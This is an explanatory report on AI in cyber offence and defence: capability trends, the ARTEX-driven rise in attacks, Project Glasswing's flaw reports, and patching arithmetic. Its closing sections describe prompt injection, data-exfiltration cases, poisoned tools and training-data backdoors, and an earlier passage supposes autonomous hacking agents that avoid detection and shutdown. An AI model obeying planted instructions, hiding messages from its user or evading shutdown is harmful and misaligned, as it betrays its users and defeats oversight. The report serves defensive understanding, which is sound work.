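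The METR figure measures performance on software tasks, not hacking. Writing software and breaking into it require similar skills, and AISI calculated that METR's software time horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure for cyber tasks. But software tasks seldom involve anyone trying to stop the model, so models may have progressed less against defended networks than on these tasks.

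AISI's cyber tasks have their own limitations. They are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. Experts were timed on just over a third of them, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so that it can compare old and new models. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and models were still improving as they approached that cap.

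By spring 2026 the test was too easy for the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time within the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It also could not say how much longer a task would have to be before the models began to fail.

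### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, could run an entire campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without constant human oversight. It would work at the level of a sophisticated criminal group, or possibly an intelligence agency. No such agent is publicly known to exist.

Besides hacking, a HACCA would have to set up and run its own computers, coordinate many copies of itself, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt as defences changed. People could do some of this for it, but each time they did, investigators would have another chance to identify them.

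An estimate published in March 2026 gave 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when HACCAs might become feasible. It extended existing trends, with doubling times of about 7 months for software tasks and 8 months for cyber tasks. A month earlier, AISI's internal work had found a shorter doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. If the number of doublings still needed is the same, this rate would shorten the wait by about 40 per cent, moving the window to between roughly spring 2027 and the end of 2028.

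The estimate for hacking looks too late. Within six months of its publication, OpenAI had a model that could find and exploit zero-days in hardened software without human guidance. There is much less evidence for the other abilities. OpenAI's browser test took 41 hours in total, not months, and Irregular found almost no progress in evading detection. Capture-the-flag challenges don't test whether an agent can pay for its own servers or recover after a defender finds half its copies. The earlier window is therefore a better guess, but mainly for agents that people still supply with money and computers.

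### From a computer network to physical damage

An intruder who controls an office network can copy or lock files but cannot yet move a valve. Operational technology usually has its own network, so the intruder has to find a link between the two, such as a computer that engineers use for maintenance. That link leads to the controllers, small computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Many older controllers carry out any correctly written command without checking who sent it.

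To do serious damage, the intruder also has to understand the particular plant. A controller stores its settings as numbers, and the same number might be an oven temperature in a bakery and a valve position in a chemical plant. The intruder needs to know what each number controls, which safety devices will respond and how soon the staff will notice. Even then, the staff may be able to run the plant by hand. Retries are less useful than in an office network because a failed attempt can trigger a safety shutdown that alerts the staff.

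Past attacks show how much preparation this takes. The makers of Stuxnet designed it to disrupt only one particular arrangement of equipment. It changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, the intruders spent months inside the power companies' networks. They used the operators' control software to cut off power to about 225,000 customers, but staff restored it within hours by working the switches manually. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, but they were discovered after accidentally triggering a shutdown.

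Cruder attacks can disrupt physical services without this knowledge. In 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and some petrol stations ran out of fuel.

AI agents have made progress in attacking simulated plants. AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the systems that control machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure did not show whether it could attack machinery. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. An AI agent can therefore get through both the computer network and the operational technology when no one is defending them. A real plant would also have equipment that the agent has never seen and staff who know how the plant normally behaves.

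AI could shorten the months of study, since an agent can read stolen manuals and wiring diagrams much faster than a person. This may be AI's most important contribution to sabotage, though faster reading will not help if the diagrams are out of date or exist only on paper. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects the danger to grow, and the headline of its *Cyber chief* announcement warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

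Public warnings so far mostly describe theft. The FBI says attackers have used AI to automate intrusions at infrastructure organisations "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration", that is, up to copying data out. But Volt Typhoon showed that an intruder who has only copied data may be preparing to do damage later.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Much of the recent increase involves ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, in which specialists, with the owner's permission, attack a network to find its weaknesses. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and attackers began misusing it within weeks. The operator sets a goal, and ARTEX pursues it against many targets at once.

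ARTEX kept spreading after the original was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, following reports of abuse. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers.

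Several campaigns show what attackers have done with the tool:

| Campaign | Scale | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise of ConnectWise, a software supplier, by a group aligned with the Chinese state | Attempted log-ins at more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts | High-level access in under three hours in several attacks |
| Vapor Panda, a group based in China | More than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries | Malicious software planted at nine |
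| Attacks on South Korean financial institutions | Number of institutions not published | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen |

The South Korean figures come from a November 2026 FBI alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). According to the alert, ARTEX also lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. ARTEX was reportedly also involved in an incident at the European Commission (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

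Official warnings became more definite over the autumn. On 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not then seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

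On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News notes that CISA gave no number and did not separate failed attempts from successful break-ins.

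Japan provides one of the few official counts. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show how many. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less.

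### Old methods made faster and cheaper

Both the UK and US agencies say that the attacks seen so far use old methods. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which Martin quotes, says that attackers are exploiting only weaknesses that were already known, and that AI tools give a typical attacker no new capability. CISA says that the tools change the tempo of attacks but not the techniques. People still chose the targets and supervised the agents in the campaigns documented so far.

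This is probably an accurate description of the autumn attacks, but it doesn't make them a minor problem. An attacker's average cost for each successful break-in is:

cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

If a skilled team spends $20,000 on each attempt and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, each success costs $100,000 on average, so the team will ignore any target worth less. If an agent costs $50 per attempt and succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, each success costs $5,000 on average. At that cost, small firms, clinics and town councils become worth attacking, even though the agent is much less skilled than the team. Vapor Panda planted malicious software at fewer than 5 per cent of its targets but still got into nine organisations.

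Speed can also change the outcome of an attack that uses no new technique. A security team that reviews its alerts every morning might catch an intruder who needs a week to gain high-level access, but it will be too late if the intruder needs only three hours.

This description may soon be out of date. The NCSC says that attackers combine freely available tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These are not the models that have found zero-days in hardened browsers. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and AISI found that the gap had since narrowed. AISI warns that the narrowing gap does not show whether open models will match the more recent jump in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, attackers who now depend on old vulnerabilities will be able to look for new ones.

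The difference between what attackers use today and what the best models can do may also explain why the NCSC has sounded both calm and alarmed. It found nothing new in the autumn attacks, but it also published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Fixing familiar weaknesses would stop most of the attacks seen so far, but an agent that can find zero-days may still get into a fully updated network.

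## Defensive cyber operations

A browser's maker can use an AI model to find new flaws in the browser as easily as an intruder can. The maker then has to write and test a fix, and everyone who uses the browser has to install it. Defenders also have to watch for intruders, contain those who get in and restore damaged systems. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the rest of this work.

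### Finding flaws

In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The contest offered $29.5 million in prizes, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025). The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Planted flaws allow exact scoring, but they may be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of review.

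Within a year, companies were finding thousands of flaws this way. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in roughly the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model.

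Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in October 2026, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). That was more than in all of 2020, its previous record year, and attackers had already exploited one of the flaws. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that September's total of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal monthly load, and that Microsoft credits language models for the volume.

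More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded worldwide in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed. Most new flaws therefore do no known harm, but because the total has doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too, to about 1,400.

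### Writing and testing a fix

The people who maintain a program must first reproduce a reported flaw and decide whether it matters. They then find the cause, change the code and test that everything else still works. AI can draft the change and many of the tests, but a maintainer has to know which other programs rely on the old behaviour.

Companies that repair their own code patch flaws the fastest. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers. As of May 2026, they took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

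If people find 500 flaws a month and fix 100, the backlog grows by 400 a month and reaches 4,800 after a year. Doubling the fixes to 200 a month would still leave 3,600. Even if nobody found another flaw, clearing 4,800 at 100 a month would take four years.

Project Glasswing's record for open-source software is similar to this example. By 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported to maintainers and 97 had been patched, according to Anthropic figures quoted on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. By 2 November, the totals on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) had risen to 5,087 and 629, an increase of about 650 reports and 100 patches a month. The backlog of flaws that need patching is smaller than the difference between these totals, because some reports are mistaken and maintainers have reason to leave some flaws alone.

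### The dispute over Project Glasswing's results

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings. On 2 November its 7,349 entries broke down as follows:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, calls these numbers damning. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws to its count but recorded only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic.

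Part of this criticism rests on the lower of two counts. VulnCheck used the 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Maintainers have therefore patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws rather than 4 per cent. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products, so a low rate for open-source projects doesn't mean that the whole programme has failed.

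VulnCheck also treats the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. An earlier VulnCheck review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), offers better evidence of outside discovery. It counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

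The criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of the findings its outside reviewers checked were real, but they had checked only 17 per cent of the candidates. About 63 per cent of the reports went to maintainers without this independent check. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 of 34 such findings, rejecting 19 as not vulnerabilities and rating the other six as low severity. Claude also overrates severity. Among findings for which both ratings were available in September, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent that way.

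Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the company's harsh tone. That commercial interest doesn't account for Stenberg's results, though they come from one project, which may not be typical.

False reports of software flaws take up time that maintainers need for repairs. Suppose a volunteer has 40 hours a month and needs 2 hours to check each report and another 6 to fix each real flaw. The volunteer can fix nearly five flaws a month if 90 per cent of reports are real, but only two and a half if 20 per cent are. An inaccurate tool can therefore increase the rate at which flaws are found while reducing the rate at which they are fixed.

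Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that open-source projects have been able to request Anthropic's unreviewed bug reports directly since October. Maintainers get warnings sooner but have to check them themselves. This suits projects with paid security staff better than those run by a single volunteer.

### Installing the fix

A fix protects only the machines on which it is installed. Many organisations test each update before installing it, because an update can break the software they depend on. They may also have to wait until a night or weekend to restart the system. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what its maker repaired, and AI makes that comparison quicker.

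If installations follow an exponential curve, the share of machines still exposed t days after the release of a fix is

exposed share = e^(−t/m)

where m is the mean installation time in days. On this curve, a machine that has not yet received the fix is equally likely to get it on any given day.

| Mean installation time | Exposed on day 5 | Exposed on day 30 | Exposed on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
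| 7 days | 49% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 30 days | 85% | 37% | 5% |
| 90 days | 95% | 72% | 37% |

If patching takes a mean of 30 days, an exploit that appears on day 5 will work on 85 per cent of machines. Organisations may be slower even when the danger is known. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

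The curve also underestimates how many machines stay exposed in the long run, because it assumes that every machine eventually gets the fix. If 10 per cent never do and the others take a mean of 30 days, 14 per cent are still exposed on day 90, instead of 5 per cent. In a company with 500 computers, that is about 70 machines through which an attacker could get in.

AI can speed up the installation of security updates by listing which machines run the affected program, testing the update on a copy of the system and putting urgent fixes first. Setting priorities is valuable because attackers use so few of the flaws. But AI can't remove the need to restart a machine, and it can't supply an update for equipment whose maker has gone out of business. Software makers can help by releasing fixes more often. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly releases, according to The Next Web.

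Defenders may soon have less time before flaws become public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90. Once a fix is available, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. If machines take an average of 30 days to install the fix, 37 per cent would still be exposed when those details are shared, compared with 22 per cent under the old rule.

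Anthropic justifies the shorter deadline by saying that secrecy now protects users less, because different AI models increasingly find the same flaws. Whether the shorter deadline is safer depends on how often attackers would find a flaw in the extra weeks a longer one would allow. Anthropic says rediscovery is rising but gives no rate. It will agree on other deadlines for software that is hard to update, including in critical infrastructure.

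### Watching, containing and recovering

Until a flaw is fixed, defenders have to catch anyone who exploits it. AI can read far more log entries than a security team and connect events that look harmless separately, such as a log-in at night followed by a large download. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had broken into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls.

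Monitoring becomes less useful when false alarms overwhelm the staff, as in the earlier example where only 1 per cent of flags were correct. But defenders have the advantage of knowing what is normal on their own networks. If a printer starts trying to log in to the payroll system, something is wrong, even if no one has seen that attack before.

Containment means stopping an intruder from going further, for example by disabling an account or disconnecting a computer. Software can do this within seconds. That speed matters when intruders can gain high-level access in under three hours, as they did in several of the ConnectWise attacks.

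Recovery takes longest because staff must find out what the intruder changed, rebuild the affected machines from clean copies, replace passwords and restart services in the right order. AI can trace the intruder's path through the logs and draft the list of machines to rebuild, but it can't make up for a missing backup. If an intruder has had access for five years, as Volt Typhoon had in some networks, every backup may contain the intruder's tools.

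### When automatic defence shuts down a needed service

Disconnecting a machine also stops whatever it was doing. Suppose that this costs C, that it prevents a loss of L if the alarm is real, and that the alarm is real with probability p. Disconnecting is worthwhile on average only if

p > C / L

If disconnecting an office laptop costs $200 in lost work and an intruder could do $100,000 of damage from it, the defender should disconnect it when there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that the alarm is real. If the machine runs a hospital's medication records and stopping it does the equivalent of $60,000 of harm, the defender should disconnect it only when that chance is at least 60 per cent, assuming the intruder could do the same damage. A single threshold for the whole network would therefore be too high for laptops or too low for hospital systems.

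Defensive software has caused large failures without any attacker. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company had released the update quickly to protect customers against new threats, so acting quickly in defence can also cause harm.

DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports a warning from Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence. If an AI agent changes a network setting that its operators don't understand, he said, it could cut off the radio of an infantryman in contact with the enemy. Stanton called this "an unacceptable risk". He wants people to understand what an agent will do before they deploy it, and suggested testing its changes on a digital twin,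 a simulated copy of the network.

A digital twin helps only if it matches the real network, and few organisations have complete records of an old network. A simpler safeguard is to vary what the software may do by machine. It could disconnect laptops by itself, suspend an important account for ten minutes while it calls a person, and leave life-support and radio systems alone. The drawback is that an intruder on a system the software must leave alone gets more time.

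### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Military theorists say the offence-defence balance favours attackers when attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyberspace favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers. For example, defenders design and can observe their own networks, and an attacker may have to get past several protections. But the attacker chooses the target and the moment, and needs to succeed only once.

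Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that no single answer applies to cyberspace as a whole. People also measure the balance between offence and defence in different ways. A new tool could make attacks more common but less damaging, which would favour offence if the measure is the number of attacks and defence if it is the damage per attack.

Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), modelled software vulnerabilities and found that growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q. The attacker can use a flaw it has found only if the defender has not found and fixed it. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker can use any given flaw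 with probability q(1 − q). If the defender fixes only a share s of them in time, that probability rises to q(1 − sq). The table gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw.

| Chance of finding each flaw (q) | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes half in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99% |

Better tools on both sides eventually leave the attacker with almost nothing if the defender fixes every flaw it finds, but they keep helping the attacker if the defender fixes only half in time. The first result also assumes that the program has a limited number of flaws, whereas developers add new ones as they write new code. A defender who uses the best tools before attackers get them would do better than the table shows.

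In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about attackers. They assume attackers are criminals who seek profit by targeting many victims with cheap attempts that mostly fail, and who run open-weight models without AI companies' safeguards.

They therefore argue that defenders should find out which flaws criminals could exploit in practice by training agents to attack. They would confine these agents to closed, audited test networks and use the results to train other agents that can only defend. If attackers exploit only about 1 flaw in 70, reliably predicting which flaws they will exploit would save maintainers a great deal of work.

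The proposal has two weak points. If an attacking agent were stolen, it would give criminals the ability its makers wanted to study. Even with a perfect forecast, somebody would still have to write and install the fix. The proposal would help most where people can repair the dangerous flaws but can't tell which ones they are.

Current evidence suggests that better tools for finding flaws favour some defenders more than others. They probably favour Mozilla, which controls Firefox's code, can release fixes itself and updates most users automatically. The advantage is much more doubtful for an organisation that depends on other people's code and installs updates by hand. More public flaws mean more work for it, and more ways in for attackers until that work is done.

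### Hospitals, towns, utilities and old military networks

Large banks and technology companies can pay skilled staff to watch their networks day and night. Lohn notes that small and medium-sized organisations can't afford large teams or the most talented defenders. A technician at a small hospital who spent ten minutes reading about each of Microsoft's October fixes would need about six working weeks. Microsoft bundles its fixes, so the technician can install many at once, but still has to check that the bundle doesn't stop the hospital's other software from working.

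Hospitals use scanners and other machines that may stay in service for 15 years or more. The manufacturer may have to approve any change, and some machines are in use nearly all the time. In May 2017 the self-spreading program WannaCry disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England, two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used.

A town or small water company may have one person responsible for all its computers and no spare pump controller for testing updates. AI agents that are cheap to run make such organisations worth attacking, but they gain least from the new tools for finding software flaws because they rarely have the right or the skill to change the code they use.

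Parts of the US military have the same problem despite far larger budgets. Stanton said the Pentagon had put off maintaining its networks over three decades, which it would never do with a tank or a ship. Like a hospital, a military headquarters may depend on old equipment that it can't easily switch off. Attackers can now use AI to combine several minor flaws, so the old practice of fixing only the critical ones leaves more openings than it once did. The US Army is building defensive agents, but they can't patch systems for which no update exists.

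Small organisations may benefit most from having others do their security work for them. If a town uses an online accounting service, the supplier can repair it once for every customer. Anthropic has also started a programme with 11 firms to bring Claude to people who defend operational technology. Suppliers and specialists can spread the cost of skilled staff over many customers, but the ConnectWise campaign showed that an attacker who breaks into a supplier may also reach its customers.

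Other protections work even when a fix is late. A small organisation can require a second proof of identity, put pumps on a separate network, and keep an offline backup, which survives an attack on the main system. A hospital that practises working on paper can also disconnect a suspicious server sooner, because doing so does less harm to patients.

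## How AI systems in a network are deceived and hijacked

An AI agent that searches or guards a network has to read text that strangers wrote, such as e-mails, web pages and parts of the network's own logs. An attacker who puts the right words in that text may be able to redirect the agent without stealing a password.

### Why a model can't separate data from instructions

Suppose a school asks an AI agent to summarise the offers that caterers have e-mailed for its canteen contract. One caterer has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any program reading the offer to put it first. The school secretary can't see the instruction, and would trust the caterer less if she could, but the agent may follow it and put that offer first.

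Prompt injection means placing text where an AI system will read it and mistake it for an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a box meant for something like a surname. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, whereas in jailbreaking the user talks a model into breaking its rules, as the spies in the 2025 campaign did by posing as security testers.

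Web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user input, such as a surname, to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the NCSC, that language models may never have an equivalent defence. The owner's request, the e-mails and earlier tool results all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model only predicts the next token. It therefore processes a request to put an offer first in much the same way whether the head teacher or a caterer wrote it.

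Developers can mark where outside text begins and train a model to give its owner's instructions priority. Both methods make hijacking less likely, but neither creates a firm boundary. Filters that block known phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted program that an outsider can trick into using its authority for them.

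An intruder can plant such an instruction even in a log. A web server typically records the name of each visitor's browser, and a visitor can change that name to almost anything. A defensive agent that later reads the log will also read whatever the intruder wrote there.

### Three conditions that make an agent dangerous

Willison warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The school's agent has all three if it can search the office mailbox, read the caterers' e-mails and send replies. A caterer could then plant an instruction to send back a rival's price. The school can prevent this by removing any one of the conditions, but each removal makes the agent less useful:

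| Condition removed | What the agent can still do | What the school loses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Summarise one offer at a time | Comparison with rival offers, last year's contract and pupils' allergies |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Work on documents that staff have written | Most of the time saved, since staff must read the offers and type in the details |
| A way to send data out | Compare all the offers and show staff the result | Automatic replies, and checks of caterers' websites |

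The last option often has the fewest drawbacks, but it means blocking more than e-mail. An agent can also leak data by loading an image or opening a link, because the web address it requests can contain the stolen information. Willison writes that companies whose products had this weakness usually fixed it by blocking the ways data could leave.

Removing an agent's ability to send data out prevents theft but not sabotage. The hidden line could still make the agent rank the caterer's offer first, and an agent that can delete files could still delete the wrong ones.

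A less drastic approach is to reduce the agent's rights whenever it reads a stranger's text. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model handling information from someone should have no more privileges than that person. The school's agent would lose access to the mailbox as soon as it opened a caterer's offer. The school could also have an ordinary program enforce a fixed rule, such as allowing only five standard replies to caterers. The program would enforce that rule whatever the model produced, but the agent could no longer answer unusual questions.

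### Tools and guides from other suppliers

An agent's owner may create all three conditions without noticing, by combining tools from different suppliers. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models, makes this easy. For example, one tool might read private files, another fetch web pages and a third post messages. Each may be safe alone, but its supplier does not know which other tools the owner will use with it. Willison also describes a single GitHub tool that met all three conditions. It could read public comments from anyone, open private projects and publish changes that revealed their contents.

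The material that agents consult while they work is another supply-chain risk. Willison reports that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this in 2025 with Google's programming agent Antigravity. It planted hidden text in an online guide to connecting two pieces of software. An agent that consulted the guide while helping a programmer with a routine job collected log-in data and code from the programmer's computer and sent them out through a web browser.

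Attackers can also plant text in the tools themselves. A model chooses among its tools partly by reading their descriptions, so a dishonest supplier, or an intruder in an honest supplier's network, could put an instruction in one. An organisation that checks a tool once and then accepts every update automatically could miss an instruction added later.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the text a model learns from. The usual aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because the testers don't know the trigger.

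Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it, which would make large models hard to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

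Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, and then produced gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough.

| Parameters | Standard amount of training text, in tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
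|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If an attacker had needed 0.1 per cent of the data, as in one earlier experiment, attacking the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length.

Gibberish is only a nuisance, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it without training the models further. They also tested other backdoors on existing models. One switched a model's output from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning (a later, smaller stage of training), made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

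Poisoning a commercial model would be harder. Its maker filters the data and then gives the model safety training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The researchers also tested only simple behaviours, so making an agent sabotage one particular kind of network might take many more documents. But the experiment suggests that a larger training set does not protect a model by diluting the poison.

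### Poisoned reference files

Many AI systems look things up while they answer, for example in a technical manual, an encyclopedia or a list of known malicious addresses. Someone who can edit such a source can change the system's answers from the next search onwards, without altering the model. State propaganda written for chatbots partly depends on this.

A false entry in a reference file can deceive a model without containing an instruction. If a manual gives the wrong pressure limit for a pump, a model that resists every prompt injection will still repeat the wrong limit. Better training against hijacking therefore does little to solve this problem. The owner of the files has to control who can edit them, record where each entry came from and keep old versions.

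### Moltbook and Microsoft Copilot

Two incidents in early 2026 exposed private data without anyone hijacking a model. The first was at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor (*Hacking Moltbook*). Such a key is normally safe to publish because rules limit what it can access, but Moltbook had not set those rules. According to Fortune (2026), anyone on the internet could read from and write to the site's core systems.

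Moltbook's database held log-in tokens for 1.5 million agent accounts, 35,000 e-mail addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained keys to the OpenAI accounts of the agents' owners, so Moltbook's mistake put those accounts at risk too. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

Write access to the database was more dangerous than the leak, because anyone could have edited a popular post to plant instructions for the thousands of agents that read it. Moltbook's first repairs stopped outsiders from reading sensitive data but not from editing posts, and Wiz altered one to prove it. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

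The second incident involved Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot Chat. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that in February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that the assistant had been summarising confidential e-mails for weeks. Business customers had labelled these e-mails as sensitive and set rules to prevent such processing, but a coding error let the assistant bypass those controls for messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

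The faults in both incidents lay in the software around the models, so a model that obeyed its owner perfectly would not have prevented either one. But an AI assistant can make an ordinary permission error worse. The first time someone asks about a subject, the assistant may find and summarise a misfiled document that might otherwise have sat unread for years.

### Planted reports in military intelligence

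An intelligence service can't avoid untrusted content, because much of its work is reading what the enemy has written. Suppose an army wants to know whether a bridge has collapsed, and puts the odds at 1 to 20. Its AI assistant finds three reports of a collapse, each of which would multiply the odds by 4 if it were independent of the others. Together they would raise the odds to 64 to 20, or a 76 per cent chance. But if one enemy officer wrote all three under different names, they count as one report at most, and the chance is no higher than 17 per cent. If the assistant summarises them as "several sources", the enemy has misled the army without hijacking the assistant.

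A planted instruction could do more damage by making the assistant leave something out. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) held a public competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which attackers usually had to hijack an agent and hide this from the user. In one scenario, they had to make an agent checking a user's inbox for urgent messages mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The user would see only a normal, helpful summary. An officer whose assistant omitted a warning in the same way would have no reason to look for it.

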